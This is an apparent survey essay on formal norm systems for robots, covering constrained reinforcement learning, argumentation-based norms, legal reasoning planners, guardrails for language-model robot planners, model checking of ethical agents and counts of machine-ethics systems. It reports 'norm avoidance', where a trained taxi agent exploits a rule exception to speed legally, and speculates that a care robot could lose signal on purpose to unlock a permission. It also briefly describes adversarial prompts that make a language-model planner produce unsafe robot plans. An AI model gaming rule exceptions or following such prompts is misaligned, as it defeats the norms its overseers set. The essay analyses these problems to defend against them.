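An algorithm can search only among policies that keep the norm, instead of penalizing violations. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) motivates this approach with a home care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly might lead it to do these things in an order the person would find strange or harmful. Breakfast should usually follow the shower, for example, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days.

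They state such constraints in a probabilistic version of stit logic, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever results from acting optimally. "Optimally" refers to a second measure of value, separate from the reward for the robot's tasks. Nobody has to write this measure down, because the algorithm needs only the content of the obligation, for example "with a probability of at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal".

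The algorithm starts with any policy that satisfies the formula. It then goes through the states one by one and replaces the current action if another brings more reward and still leaves a high enough probability of success. It stops when no single replacement helps. Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the resulting policy satisfies the norm and is a local optimum, so changing several actions at once might still improve it.

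The proof seems to have a gap. Suppose the required probability of success is 0.85. The robot's first action leads to a second state with a probability of 0.95. There, it can choose an action that succeeds with a probability of 0.9, or one that earns more reward but succeeds with a probability of 0.85. The algorithm allows the second choice because it meets the threshold in that state. But the chance of success from the start is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, so the policy no longer satisfies the norm. Checking the whole policy after each change would close the gap.

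The experiments used two tiny decision processes, one with four states and one with six that represented a simplified robot on a grid. On the smaller one, the algorithm found the best permissible policy for both norms. On the larger one, it got stuck in a poorer policy. Occasional random changes helped it escape, but for the norm about the hazard, even the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicting norms. If no policy satisfies the formula, their algorithm has no policy to start from.

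### From stakeholders to a trained agent

The methods so far assume a single set of norms. Alcaraz's thesis at the University of Luxembourg considers several people or organisations that may disagree about when a norm applies. The resulting system, π-NoCCHIO, covers every step from their arguments to a trained agent.

Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the situation into arguments and records which arguments attack which. For a self-driving taxi, a norm might forbid stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar produces an argument against applying this norm, that the vehicle is a taxi. The police's avatar attacks that argument with another, that there is a parking space nearby.

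The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with the rest. Here it accepts the argument about the parking space, rejects the exception for taxis, and therefore upholds the ban. If two arguments attack each other and the process cannot settle which to accept, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide. The program counts a violation if the agent has broken a norm that is upheld at the end.

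The agent then learns separate Q-values for reward and violations, as in Neufeld's method. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the most reward. In the basic version all norms count equally, so when they conflict, the agent will choose one grave violation over two trivial ones. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms to fix this.

A variant allows a small number of expected violations. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent chooses the first action, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 chooses the second. The agent applies the tolerance separately at every step, so violations could add up over a long task.

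Alcaraz tested the system in a 10-by-10 grid world, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping illegally. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, the agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without any violation. In another version, an operator could reimpose the speed limit at random moments, and the agent learned to obey it. When the grid contained a short cut across the pavement, the tolerant agent took it but the strict one did not.

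In one version, the taxi lost no points for time spent without a passenger. Speeding was allowed in the evening if a passenger was on board, because the passenger then counted as late. The agent waited until evening to set off so that it could drive fast. It broke no norm and earned the maximum of 140.5 points. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter of the thesis to reducing it.

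Norm avoidance is a problem for any learning robot whose norms have exceptions. The care robot's overseers might let it give a harmless painkiller without permission when its connection to the supervisor is down. A robot that earns reward for quick pain relief would then have an incentive to call the supervisor when the connection is bad, or to park where there is no signal. The exception would also have to require that the robot did not bring about the loss of contact itself.

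After training, the avatars are no longer needed, and Alcaraz recommends removing them to protect the stakeholders' private information. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident. Without them, the deployed agent is considerably less transparent, because it contains only numbers and does not record which norm led to a decision.

### Legal reasoning for a simulated robot arm

Waldner and colleagues, in a paper from September 2026, combine defeasible deontic logic with a planner that has to recognise its surroundings from camera images. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, from one cell to the one opposite. The direct route often leads through the centre, which is normally forbidden. A coloured sign changes what the law requires:

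| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Ban | The cube must not be in the centre cell |
| Yellow sign | The cube must first go to a yellow cell to check in |
| Check-in | The sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre, and red if it has not |
| Green sign | The cube may enter the centre, and this permission overrides the ban |
| Red sign | The arm must stop |
| Repair | If the cube is in the centre illegally, it must leave |
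| Amendment, added during a run | When the sign is white, the cube must return to its starting cell |

Oddly, the red sign creates a duty to enter the centre, which contradicts the ban. Another rule stops the arm when it is permitted both to enter and to stay out. But the cube may also do either under a green sign, as with any optional act, and the arm still moves. The software must therefore count permissions more narrowly than the rule's wording suggests.

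The arm plans with a learned world model, DINO-WM, which compresses a camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how a push would change them. Small programs called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from these numbers. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes up to three moves deep and uses the predicted positions to test each push against the law. The arm carries out only the first push of the best plan, then plans again from a new camera image.

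Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that differ only in how they treat a predicted violation. The "realistic" agent ignores it. The "social" agent cuts the push from the tree. The "deviant" agent puts a price on it, and breaks the law if this brings the cube more than half a cell closer to the goal. Each agent made 400 attempts. When Waldner and colleagues scored the ban on the centre cell by itself, they obtained these results:

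| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of laws, the social agent complied in 64.7 per cent of its attempts, almost six times the rate of the agent without laws. Its violations came mainly from errors in predicting the cube's position, since an agent with the same planner and laws complied in 93 per cent of attempts when it was given the true position. The predicted position was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide. In one push out of a hundred, it was off by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

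The errors also triggered unwarranted punishments. The duty to leave the centre arose 129 times for the social agent, and 68 of those times the cube wasn't there. When the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side, compliance rose substantially, to 88.7 per cent, and the arm reached its goal more often. Waldner and colleagues leave finding the best margin to future work.

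The arm responded to changes in the law. When the ban was in force and the cube was outside the centre, the social agent moved it in on 7.4 per cent of its decisions, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign permitted it. In a separate experiment, the amendment took effect mid-run. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of 400 runs, mostly because the arm had already used a permission that the amendment revoked. The repair rule got the cube out by the next step in 114 of those runs.

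Measured compliance also depends on what counts as being "in" the centre. The ban could apply to the cube's centre point or to any part of the cube, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs of the social agent in all four ways, and compliance ranged from 65.5 per cent under the strictest reading to 97.8 per cent under the most lenient. A legislator who wrote "keep out of the centre" would probably never consider the difference, so an engineer ends up making a decision that changes the result more than the safety margin did. Overseers should therefore state how to measure compliance with each norm as well as what the norm requires.

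The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so for a law of this size the reasoning adds negligible time. The planner is still far too slow for work around people. The simulation also prevented the cube from rotating, which a real cube would do.

### Language models as planners

Many newer robots use a language model to turn a request into a sequence of steps. The model can suggest sensible plans for tasks nobody programmed, but its plans are not guaranteed to follow the norms, and a user may get it to produce a harmful one. Temporal logic offers a way to check a finished plan, because the plan is a sequence of states that an automaton can read step by step.

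RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts with general safety rules in ordinary language and a map of what the robot has found around it. A second language model, which the user cannot prompt, applies the rules to the map and writes temporal-logic formulas, such as one that forbids the robot to block a particular exit. A conventional algorithm then compares the proposed plan with the formulas and, if they conflict, keeps as much of the plan as the formulas allow.

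Ravichandran and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, with prompts designed to make the planner misbehave. The robot carried out 92 per cent of the unsafe plans without the guard and less than 2.5 per cent with it, and the guard didn't reduce its performance on harmless tasks. The formal guarantee covers only the step from the formulas to the plan, so it doesn't help if the second model overlooks an exit.

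SELP, a planner that Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses part of this problem. It has a language model translate an instruction into temporal logic several times, groups the logically equivalent formulas, and uses a formula from the largest group. As the model writes the plan, SELP blocks any step that would violate that formula. Choosing from the largest group filters out occasional translation errors, but not an error that most of the translations share.

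## Verifying that a robot keeps its norms

RoboGuard's formal guarantee covers only the step from formulas to plan. Every proof about a robot has similar limits, because people can prove things only about objects they have defined exactly, and nobody can define a machine moving around a hospital ward that exactly. So it matters which object a proof is about.

| Object of the proof | What it could establish for the care robot | What it leaves open |
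|---|---|---|
| The rules | The ethical code never both requires and forbids giving a tablet | Whether any program follows the code |
| The decision program | The program never selects "give the tablet" unless it believes that it has permission | Whether the belief is true, and what the arm does next |
| A model of the world | On the modelled ward, no patient receives an unauthorised tablet | Whether the real ward behaves like the model |

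No proof covers the machine itself, with its worn gripper and dirty camera lens. Engineers have to test that.

### Searching every run of an agent program

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have concentrated on the program that makes a robot's decisions. In their designs, this small agent program makes the high-level choices, and ordinary control software does the steering or walking. The agent program contains beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). The programmer also supplies rules for choosing steps based on these beliefs and goals. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this division for autonomous systems in general, because engineers can verify the choices a symbolic program makes.

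The verification method is model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a program or model to test whether a property holds in all of them. Many model checkers work on a separate description of the program, which may not match the program itself. Dennis and Fisher use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which can run the actual agent program. When the program checks for new perceptions, AJPF supplies one combination and runs the program until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, then goes back and supplies another. Three yes-or-no perceptions give eight combinations, and AJPF tries them all, even those that are unlikely in practice.

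Engineers state the properties in linear temporal logic with an added operator B for belief. For the medication rule, they could check always(give → B permission). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this approach. AJPF runs before the robot starts, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what they asked for.

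### Three emergencies for an unmanned aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave the agent program of a simulated civilian aircraft a ranked list of ethical concerns. They assumed that its normal plans were already ethical and obeyed the Rules of the Air, so the agent uses the ranking only when it has no plan available or its current one isn't working. It then requests new routes from a route planner, each labelled with the concerns it puts at risk. The agent prefers the route whose gravest concern is least serious. If routes tie, it prefers the one that risks fewer concerns of that rank, and so on down the ranks.

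In one case, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of staff has strayed onto the airfield on the right. A higher rank means a graver concern:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) |

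The agent turns left. In another case, an aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent switches to a different ranking for emergency avoidance. Under this ranking, hitting an aircraft is worst, followed by hitting an object, and then by breaking a Rule of the Air, such as the duty to turn right.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a third case, an aircraft's emergency landing. The possible sites are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. The ranking puts people first, then animals, the aircraft and property. AJPF checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. The ranking does not distinguish the road from the field with power lines, because both put only property at risk.

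*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives the general result that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) restates the property: if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other options were worse.

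The beliefs in this result include the planner's labels, which Dennis and colleagues wrote by hand for each scenario. If a real planner overlooked the member of staff, turning right would seem to risk only the aircraft itself. The agent would then prefer turning right to turning left and might run the person over, even though the theorem would still hold.

It would also hold if somebody entered the ranking backwards. The printed program for the brake failure has the numbers in the opposite order to the text, with 4 for the agent's own aircraft and 1 for the manned one. The program for the head-on approach gives 4 to the most serious concern, as the text does. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so the reversal is probably just a mistake in the listing. But an agent that applied the text's rule to the printed numbers would follow its ranking correctly and still go straight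 on towards the manned aircraft.

### Winfield's consequence engine on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used AJPF to check Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and picks the one safest for people. AJPF requires a Java program with a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine in Java and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid that has a hole in the centre square. The robot and two "humans" start along one side, and at each step each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

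Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because humans sometimes do fall in when the hole blocks the robot's path to them and the robot can move only in a straight line. They therefore proved a weaker property. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never afterwards believes that the human has fallen in.

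They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, one human never falls in and the other does with a probability of 0.71875, so the robot always saves at least one human and saves both about 28 per cent of the time. Winfield's physical robots saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in a single step. A robot that moves this fast also has no time to waver between two rescues, which often made the physical robots fail.

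They also checked the engine without a grid. AJPF gave it four abstract actions and assigned each one any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted that all the other actions would too. It selected an action that it predicted would put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would do the same or would harm the human.

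This second proof is more useful because it doesn't depend on the grid, but it applies to the rewritten engine, which the laboratory robots never ran. The original Python program added up weighted scores, whereas the new engine considers humans first and the robot second. The new engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only bad options.

### Two or three tasks for a humanoid robot

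In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, brought the proof closer to the robot. They wrote the ethical module of a Nao humanoid in a restricted style of Python, a language roboticists already use, and built a translator that converts the module into a form AJPF can search. (AJPF still checks a translation, so they recommend that somebody build a model checker for Python itself.)

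The researchers tested the module with Asimov's three laws, without endorsing them: keep humans from harm, obey orders, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. The module chooses among tasks such as "walk to object B" or "intercept the person here", but it doesn't calculate distances. Other software simulates the tasks and, for each pair, reports which one does better under each law or whether they tie. For the check, AJPF supplied every possible combination of these reports.

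Bremner and colleagues verified one property for each law:

- **First law:** the robot never chooses a task that puts the human in significant danger if another would keep the human safer.
- **Second law:** if it chooses a task that carries out the human's order less well than another, the other task would put the human in more danger.
- **Third law:** if it chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself than another, the other would be worse for the human or for the order.

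The formulas printed for the first and third laws don't match these descriptions. Taken literally, the formula for the first law would forbid the robot from choosing a task that is safer for the human than the alternative. The module would immediately fail a check against that formula, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed version. It shows why overseers need the English version next to the formula and someone to compare the two.

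| Property | Two tasks (1,192 states) | Three tasks (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

These times are for an ordinary desktop computer. Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even after Bremner and colleagues had narrowed the search. Their first attempt with three tasks ran for a week before they stopped it.

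AJPF was spending time checking combinations of reports that could never occur together, for example that task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. No task is best in such a circle, so the module selects none. An attempt to prove that the robot always chooses a task therefore failed quickly. Bremner and colleagues then assumed that the comparisons never form a circle. With this assumption, AJPF finished the search and also proved that the robot always chooses a task.

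In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues justify the assumption with informal proofs from ordinary facts about space. One such fact is that if position A is closer to a danger than position B, and B is closer than C, then A is closer than C. They also point to a method that turns such assumptions into a monitor, a program that runs on the robot and can react if an assumption turns out to be false.

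They consider three tasks sufficient because the robot's planner adds three when a person is heading for danger. But the planner adds them to the tasks the robot already has, and in the rescue experiments the module compared five tasks, so AJPF didn't cover the rescue itself. A short argument by hand extends the result to five tasks, since picking the best item from a ranking works the same way for five items as for three. For a module with more complicated rules, such an argument might not exist.

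### The house that would not evacuate

All these proofs take the ranking of concerns as given. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish between checking that a program applies its ethical theory correctly and checking that the theory leads to the right decisions. For the second, they use scenarios in which people agree on the answer.

Their example is a smart home that controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. It applies the doctrine of double effect through a reimplementation of HERA, the system that tests causal models against moral principles. A fire breaks out at night. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to switch on the lights and tell everyone to evacuate.

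The house did not turn on the lights because the doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Having the lights on counts as slightly bad, and it is a means to people's safety because they need to see in order to leave. Dennis and her co-authors on the original system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights, so that the light itself no longer counts as bad.

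The simplified model they print has another fault. The doctrine also requires the agent to intend at least one effect with a positive value. The model's only intended effects are that the lights are on and that people leave the house, but it assigns the positive value to a third effect, that people are safe. If effects without a stated value count as zero, the house would not evacuate anyone in daylight either. Checking the property "if there is a fire, the house always attempts an evacuation" would reveal both faults.

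Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system can be incorrect even after its stakeholders have read and approved its explicit rules. I find this convincing because each line of the model looks reasonable and the fault appears only when a program combines them. Scenario checks find such faults only in the situations somebody thinks to write down. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions a related test, advocated by Anderson and colleagues, that compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

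### What a self-driving car ought to do

Many controllers choose whatever maximizes a score, so they have no list of principles for anybody to approve. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas have developed ways to work out what obligations such a controller has. They use Horty's stit logic, which ranks actions by the value of their possible futures. In this logic, an agent ought to see to something if every optimal action guarantees it, and an action is optimal if no other action beats it (Shea-Blymyer 2021, *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*).

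Suppose braking leaves only futures worth 10, while changing lanes leaves futures worth 3 to 9. Braking is then the only optimal action. If the car keeps a safe distance in every future that braking leaves open, it ought to keep a safe distance.

Makarova and Abbas describe how to automate this reasoning for a controller modeled as a Markov decision process. The software first finds the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy fixes every choice, so only chance remains, and a standard probabilistic model checker can test a statement such as "with a probability of at least 0.5, the agent reaches the goal and avoids the pit". If the statement is true, the agent is obligated to bring it about, and it meets this obligation if it acts optimally.

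The obligations therefore come from the values the designers chose. If they reward speed so much that the best policy is to tailgate, the check will report that the car ought to tailgate. Overseers can use this to diagnose problems by comparing the controller's obligations with the ones they wanted it to have. But a car that meets all its obligations in this sense may still break every norm in the ethical code.

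Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the same logic to analyze Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which include not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. They concluded that the rules had undesirable consequences and needed refinement.

However, the logic can have some unwanted consequences. Shea-Blymyer discusses a holiday cottage that must have no fence, but whose fence must be white if it has one. He gives a future without a fence a value of 9, one with a white fence 8, and one with a fence of another colour 7, so the owner ought to have no fence. If the owner has one anyway, the logic compares only the futures with a fence, so the fence ought to be white. This handles a contrary-to-duty obligation without contradiction, as long as the owner could have avoided the fence.

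If the fence is unavoidable, the contradiction returns, because in this logic an agent ought to see to whatever is already settled. A car can easily get into the same position. If another driver cuts in so closely that the car cannot restore a safe distance within the next second, it is settled that the distance will be unsafe for that second. The logic then implies that the car ought to keep an unsafe distance, while the rule implies that it ought not to. An engineer who derived this contradiction from a set of traffic rules would have to work out whether to change the rules or the logic.

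### Traffic law as a ready-made code

Traffic law gives researchers norms that somebody has already written down and that courts have interpreted. The German road traffic regulations, for example, require drivers as a rule to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues expressed this and other motorway rules in a temporal logic with time limits. Their version of the distance rule has roughly this form:

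always(another vehicle is ahead in the same lane ∧ it has not just cut in → the distance to it is safe)

The exception for vehicles that have just cut in gives the driver a fixed time to restore the distance. It avoids the contradiction described above because the duty does not apply while the driver cannot fulfil it.

"Safe" still needs a definition. A formula can add the distance the car covers during the driver's reaction time to its braking distance, and then subtract the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. Suppose that both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is one second, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 30 metres. If we assume that the car behind can brake at only 6, the safe distance is about 49 metres. A driver who follows at 40 metres complies with the law under the first assumption and breaks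 it under the second. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses a similar formula, but also allows for the car behind speeding up during its reaction time.)

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of motorway traffic. This is a good test because human drivers produce situations that the formulas' designers may not have considered. But when a formula flags a driver, engineers can't tell from the recording whether the driver broke the law or the formula is stricter than the law. If it flags a large share of ordinary drivers, they should ask a lawyer about the numbers in the formula before they build a car that follows them.

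### A verified program with fallible sensors

Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing. They claim only that a verified robot acts for the right reasons, given what it believes. Their own robot got every position from four cameras around the arena, but it still misjudged how long its movements would take. It approached the "human" from the side instead of waiting in the "human's" path, and the rescue worked because the robot updated its plan about once a second.

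A care robot would have to rely on much weaker evidence. Suppose its program provably never gives a tablet without believing it has permission, but the robot wrongly registers permission in one of every 500 consultations. If it consults the supervisor ten times a day, it will give an unauthorised tablet about every 50 days without violating the proven property. Some properties even become easier to satisfy as the sensors get worse. A robot with a broken camera never believes anyone is in danger, so it trivially satisfies the property that Dennis and colleagues proved on the grid.

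The best defence of these conditional guarantees is that they help people find the fault. If a patient receives an unauthorised tablet, investigators can look up what the robot believed at that moment. Bremner and colleagues' robot logs its beliefs, the rule it applied and its comparisons between tasks. If the log contains a belief that the supervisor had agreed, the fault lies in perception or in the records. If it doesn't, the software on the robot differs from the verified version, one of the proof's assumptions was false, or the arm did something the program hadn't selected. With an unverified program, investigators would also have to search the decision rules.

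This helps engineers and courts, but it doesn't reduce the number of unauthorised tablets. Estimating that number requires a model that includes the sensors. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) criticises earlier work for verifying the decision process in isolation, and builds a probabilistic model of a whole agent, an unmanned aircraft, using figures from small simulations. The result is a probability, which the overseers can compare with the rate they are willing to accept. It is only as accurate as the figures in the model, and the consequence engine's results, 28 per cent on the grid and 9 per cent on the floor, show how far off a crude model can be.

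## How many such systems exist and how far they were tested

The names Arkin, Bringsjord, Scheutz, Malle, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield recur throughout the work on formal norm systems. This suggests that the field is small, but there may also be many lesser-known authors. Surveys of machine ethics, which is research on making machines behave ethically, can help check this, although none counts exactly the systems that matter here, in which a program reasons from formal norms and the result affects what a robot does.

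### The count of 2020

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough count in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They searched eight databases for "implementation" together with any of seven terms, such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". Of the 706 results, 37 met the selection criteria. Checking related work and other publications by the same first authors brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

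A paper qualified if its main focus was ethical behaviour and it either implemented a system or described one in enough detail to build. Software without a body counted as a machine. The figure of 48 is therefore not a count of robots or of programs that anyone had run.

Most of the papers used logic in a broad sense. Tolmeijer and colleagues place 33 of the 49 at least partly under logical reasoning, but this heading covers any system with rules, including Winfield's consequence engine. The numbers fall quickly as the definition narrows:

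| Definition | Papers |
|---|---|
| A machine with explicit ethical considerations | 49 |
| Some form of logical reasoning | 33 |
| A physical or simulated robot | About 12 |
| Deontic logic | 5 |
| Deontic logic and more than partial use of a robot | 0 |

The survey gives no separate figure for physical robots. The last row is the most informative, because it means that few people used both the logic of obligation and robots.

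Evaluation was weak too. In the classification by Tolmeijer and colleagues, 25 of 50 entries (one paper has two) had no evaluation or only an informal one, although their text says over half. In 14 of these, the authors only worked through example scenarios or called the results reasonable, and in 11 they did not evaluate the system at all. In the other half, 15 entries had the machine's output compared with a standard such as expert judgement, nine had a formal proof, and one had both. Arkin's governor is among the informal cases, although it was run in simulated missions.

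Only 27 per cent of the machines processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person first had to encode at least part of each situation. This is acceptable for a program that advises an ethics committee, but a care robot can't wait for someone to enter that the patient is awake and in pain.

### What later searches add

These figures are out of date, and later surveys update them only in part. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) discusses selected systems but does not count them. Nallur finds them concentrated in very few domains and notes that researchers usually test a system by checking whether it resolves a dilemma in the expected way. For example, the Andersons' system for advising on patients who refuse treatment was a proof of concept that nobody tested with users at work.

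Learning agents have attracted much of the recent interest. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 results. They report keeping 48 papers in their description of the method, but 62 in their introduction. They class 12 works as deontological, a category in which they include agents that follow codified social norms.

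Almost none of this work involved robots. The test settings that Vishwanath and colleagues describe are mostly grid worlds, games and simulated communities that share resources, and none of their five categories is for physical robots. The two most sophisticated simulations modeled an electricity grid and a financial market. Teams rarely used each other's settings, so they generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Such a comparison can show that the norms have an effect, but not that one way of handling norms is better than another.

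*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a representative overview that concentrates on single agents. It lists ten works that guide agents by the rules of a particular domain, such as the laws of war, or by social norms. Only one appeared after 2020, a 2022 paper by Collenette, Dennis and Fisher on the Highway Code, Britain's rules for road users. The list is a selection of examples, so it suggests but can't prove that the rule-based side of the field has grown slowly.

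The bachelor's thesis *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025) has a narrower scope and reviews only nine studies. These studies built aspects of moral reasoning into cognitive architectures (general designs for an artificial mind, such as DIARC) or similar frameworks. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) is a more up-to-date survey of implementations across the whole field.

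### Why the total depends on the definition

Research on norms among software agents is well established. Malle and colleagues name it as one of the two programmes that have dominated computational research on norms, along with deontic logic, and it has had its own handbook since 2018. Most of this literature falls outside the surveys of machine ethics because norms such as those for bidding in an electronic auction have no particular ethical content.

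The surveys also miss systems that clearly belong. The 49 papers leave out Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner for conflicting norms, Briggs and Scheutz's robots that refuse commands, and the car planners that break as few traffic rules as possible. One likely reason is that the papers on these systems are about norms, planning or human-robot interaction and don't use the term "machine ethics". Tolmeijer and colleagues also excluded theses and kept only one paper per author when several described similar systems.

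A strict definition would remove most of the 48 machines in the 2020 count, and a wider search would add some that the survey did not cover.

### The systems one by one

The following list covers the main systems that people have run or worked through and shows how far each was tested. It leaves out mere proposals, such as the extensions to DIARC's action manager. "Outside the laboratory" means use or testing in an ordinary setting.

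| Group and system | Year | Norm language | Number of norms | Robot | Test | Outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringsjord's group: intensive care | 2006 | Deontic stit logic | 1 or 2 per code | None | Proofs about four codes | No |
| Arkin's group: ethical governor | 2006–2009 | Predicate logic with labels | Unknown | Simulated drone | Demonstration missions | No |
| Dennis, Fisher and colleagues: aircraft | 2013–2016 | Ranked concerns | 4 in the brake failure | Simulated aircraft | Scenarios and model checking | No |
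| Bringsjord's group: weakness of will | 2014 | Deontic cognitive event calculus | Unknown | Two physical robots | Demonstration | Unknown |
| Winfield's group: consequence engine | 2014 | Harm scores in program code | 1 built-in priority | Physical e-pucks | Repeated rescues, 33 with two robots in danger | No |
| Briggs and Scheutz: refusing commands | 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Physical humanoids | Demonstrations | No |
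| Arkin's group: Parkinson's care | 2017 | Rules labelled as obligations or prohibitions | Unknown | Unknown | Trials with people aged 50 or over | Unknown |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord: double effect | 2017 | Deontic cognitive event calculus | 1 doctrine with 6 clauses | None | Two simulated trolley problems | No |
| Lindner and colleagues: HERA and Immanuel | 2017 | Logical principles over causal models | At least 3 | Physical head and upper body | Conversations with people | Unknown |
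| Kasenberg and Scheutz: norm conflicts | 2018 | Linear temporal logic | 4 | Simulated vacuum cleaner | Four scenarios | No |
| Vanderelst and Winfield: ethical layer | 2018 | Values of outcomes in program code | 3 | Physical Naos | Laboratory experiments | No |
| Bremner, Dennis and colleagues: ethical module | 2019 | Rules in restricted Python | 3 | Physical Nao | Model checking and rescues in an arena | No |
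| Ayub and Wagner: learning by asking | 2020 | Norms with intervals of evidence | 24 table entries | Physical Pepper | Ten stops on a campus | Yes, but only to collect norms |
| Neufeld and colleagues: normative supervisor | 2021–2022 | Defeasible deontic logic | Varies | None (Pac-Man) | Simulated games | No |
| Troquard and colleagues: SLEEC rules | 2024 | Classical logic | 1 worked example | None | Worked example in two programs | No |
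| Makarova and Abbas: constrained learning | 2025 | Probabilistic stit logic | 1 at a time | None | Two small decision processes | No |
| Ravichandran and colleagues: RoboGuard | 2025 | Temporal logic written by a language model | Varies with the surroundings | Simulated and physical wheeled robot | Prompts designed to cause harm | Unknown |
| Alcaraz: π-NoCCHIO | 2026 | Defeasible norms | 3 in the taxi example | None (grid world) | Training runs | No |
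| Waldner and colleagues: legal planner | 2026 | Defeasible deontic logic | At least 8 | Simulated arm | 400 attempts per agent | No |

Eight of the 19 systems ran on physical robots, but formal norms clearly decided what the robot did in only four: the robots given an incentive to break the principles of just war, the robots that refuse commands, the Nao that performs a rescue, and RoboGuard's wheeled robot. Of the other four, Pepper collected norms without acting on them, Immanuel only discussed dilemmas, and Winfield's two systems have norms built into the code that scores outcomes. Nallur points out that this is fragile, since a typing error that leaves the program valid could reverse the robot's priorities.

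Four is not a worldwide total, and a broader count would include Winfield's robots. Even so, none of the 19 is known to have gone into regular use. The hand-written sets of norms are also small, with about eight norms at most where the number is known. A care robot in a hospital would need norms on medication, consent, privacy, hygiene and visitors from the start. Tests with so few norms show little about how often the norms in a longer code would conflict.

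### The Navy's project on moral competence

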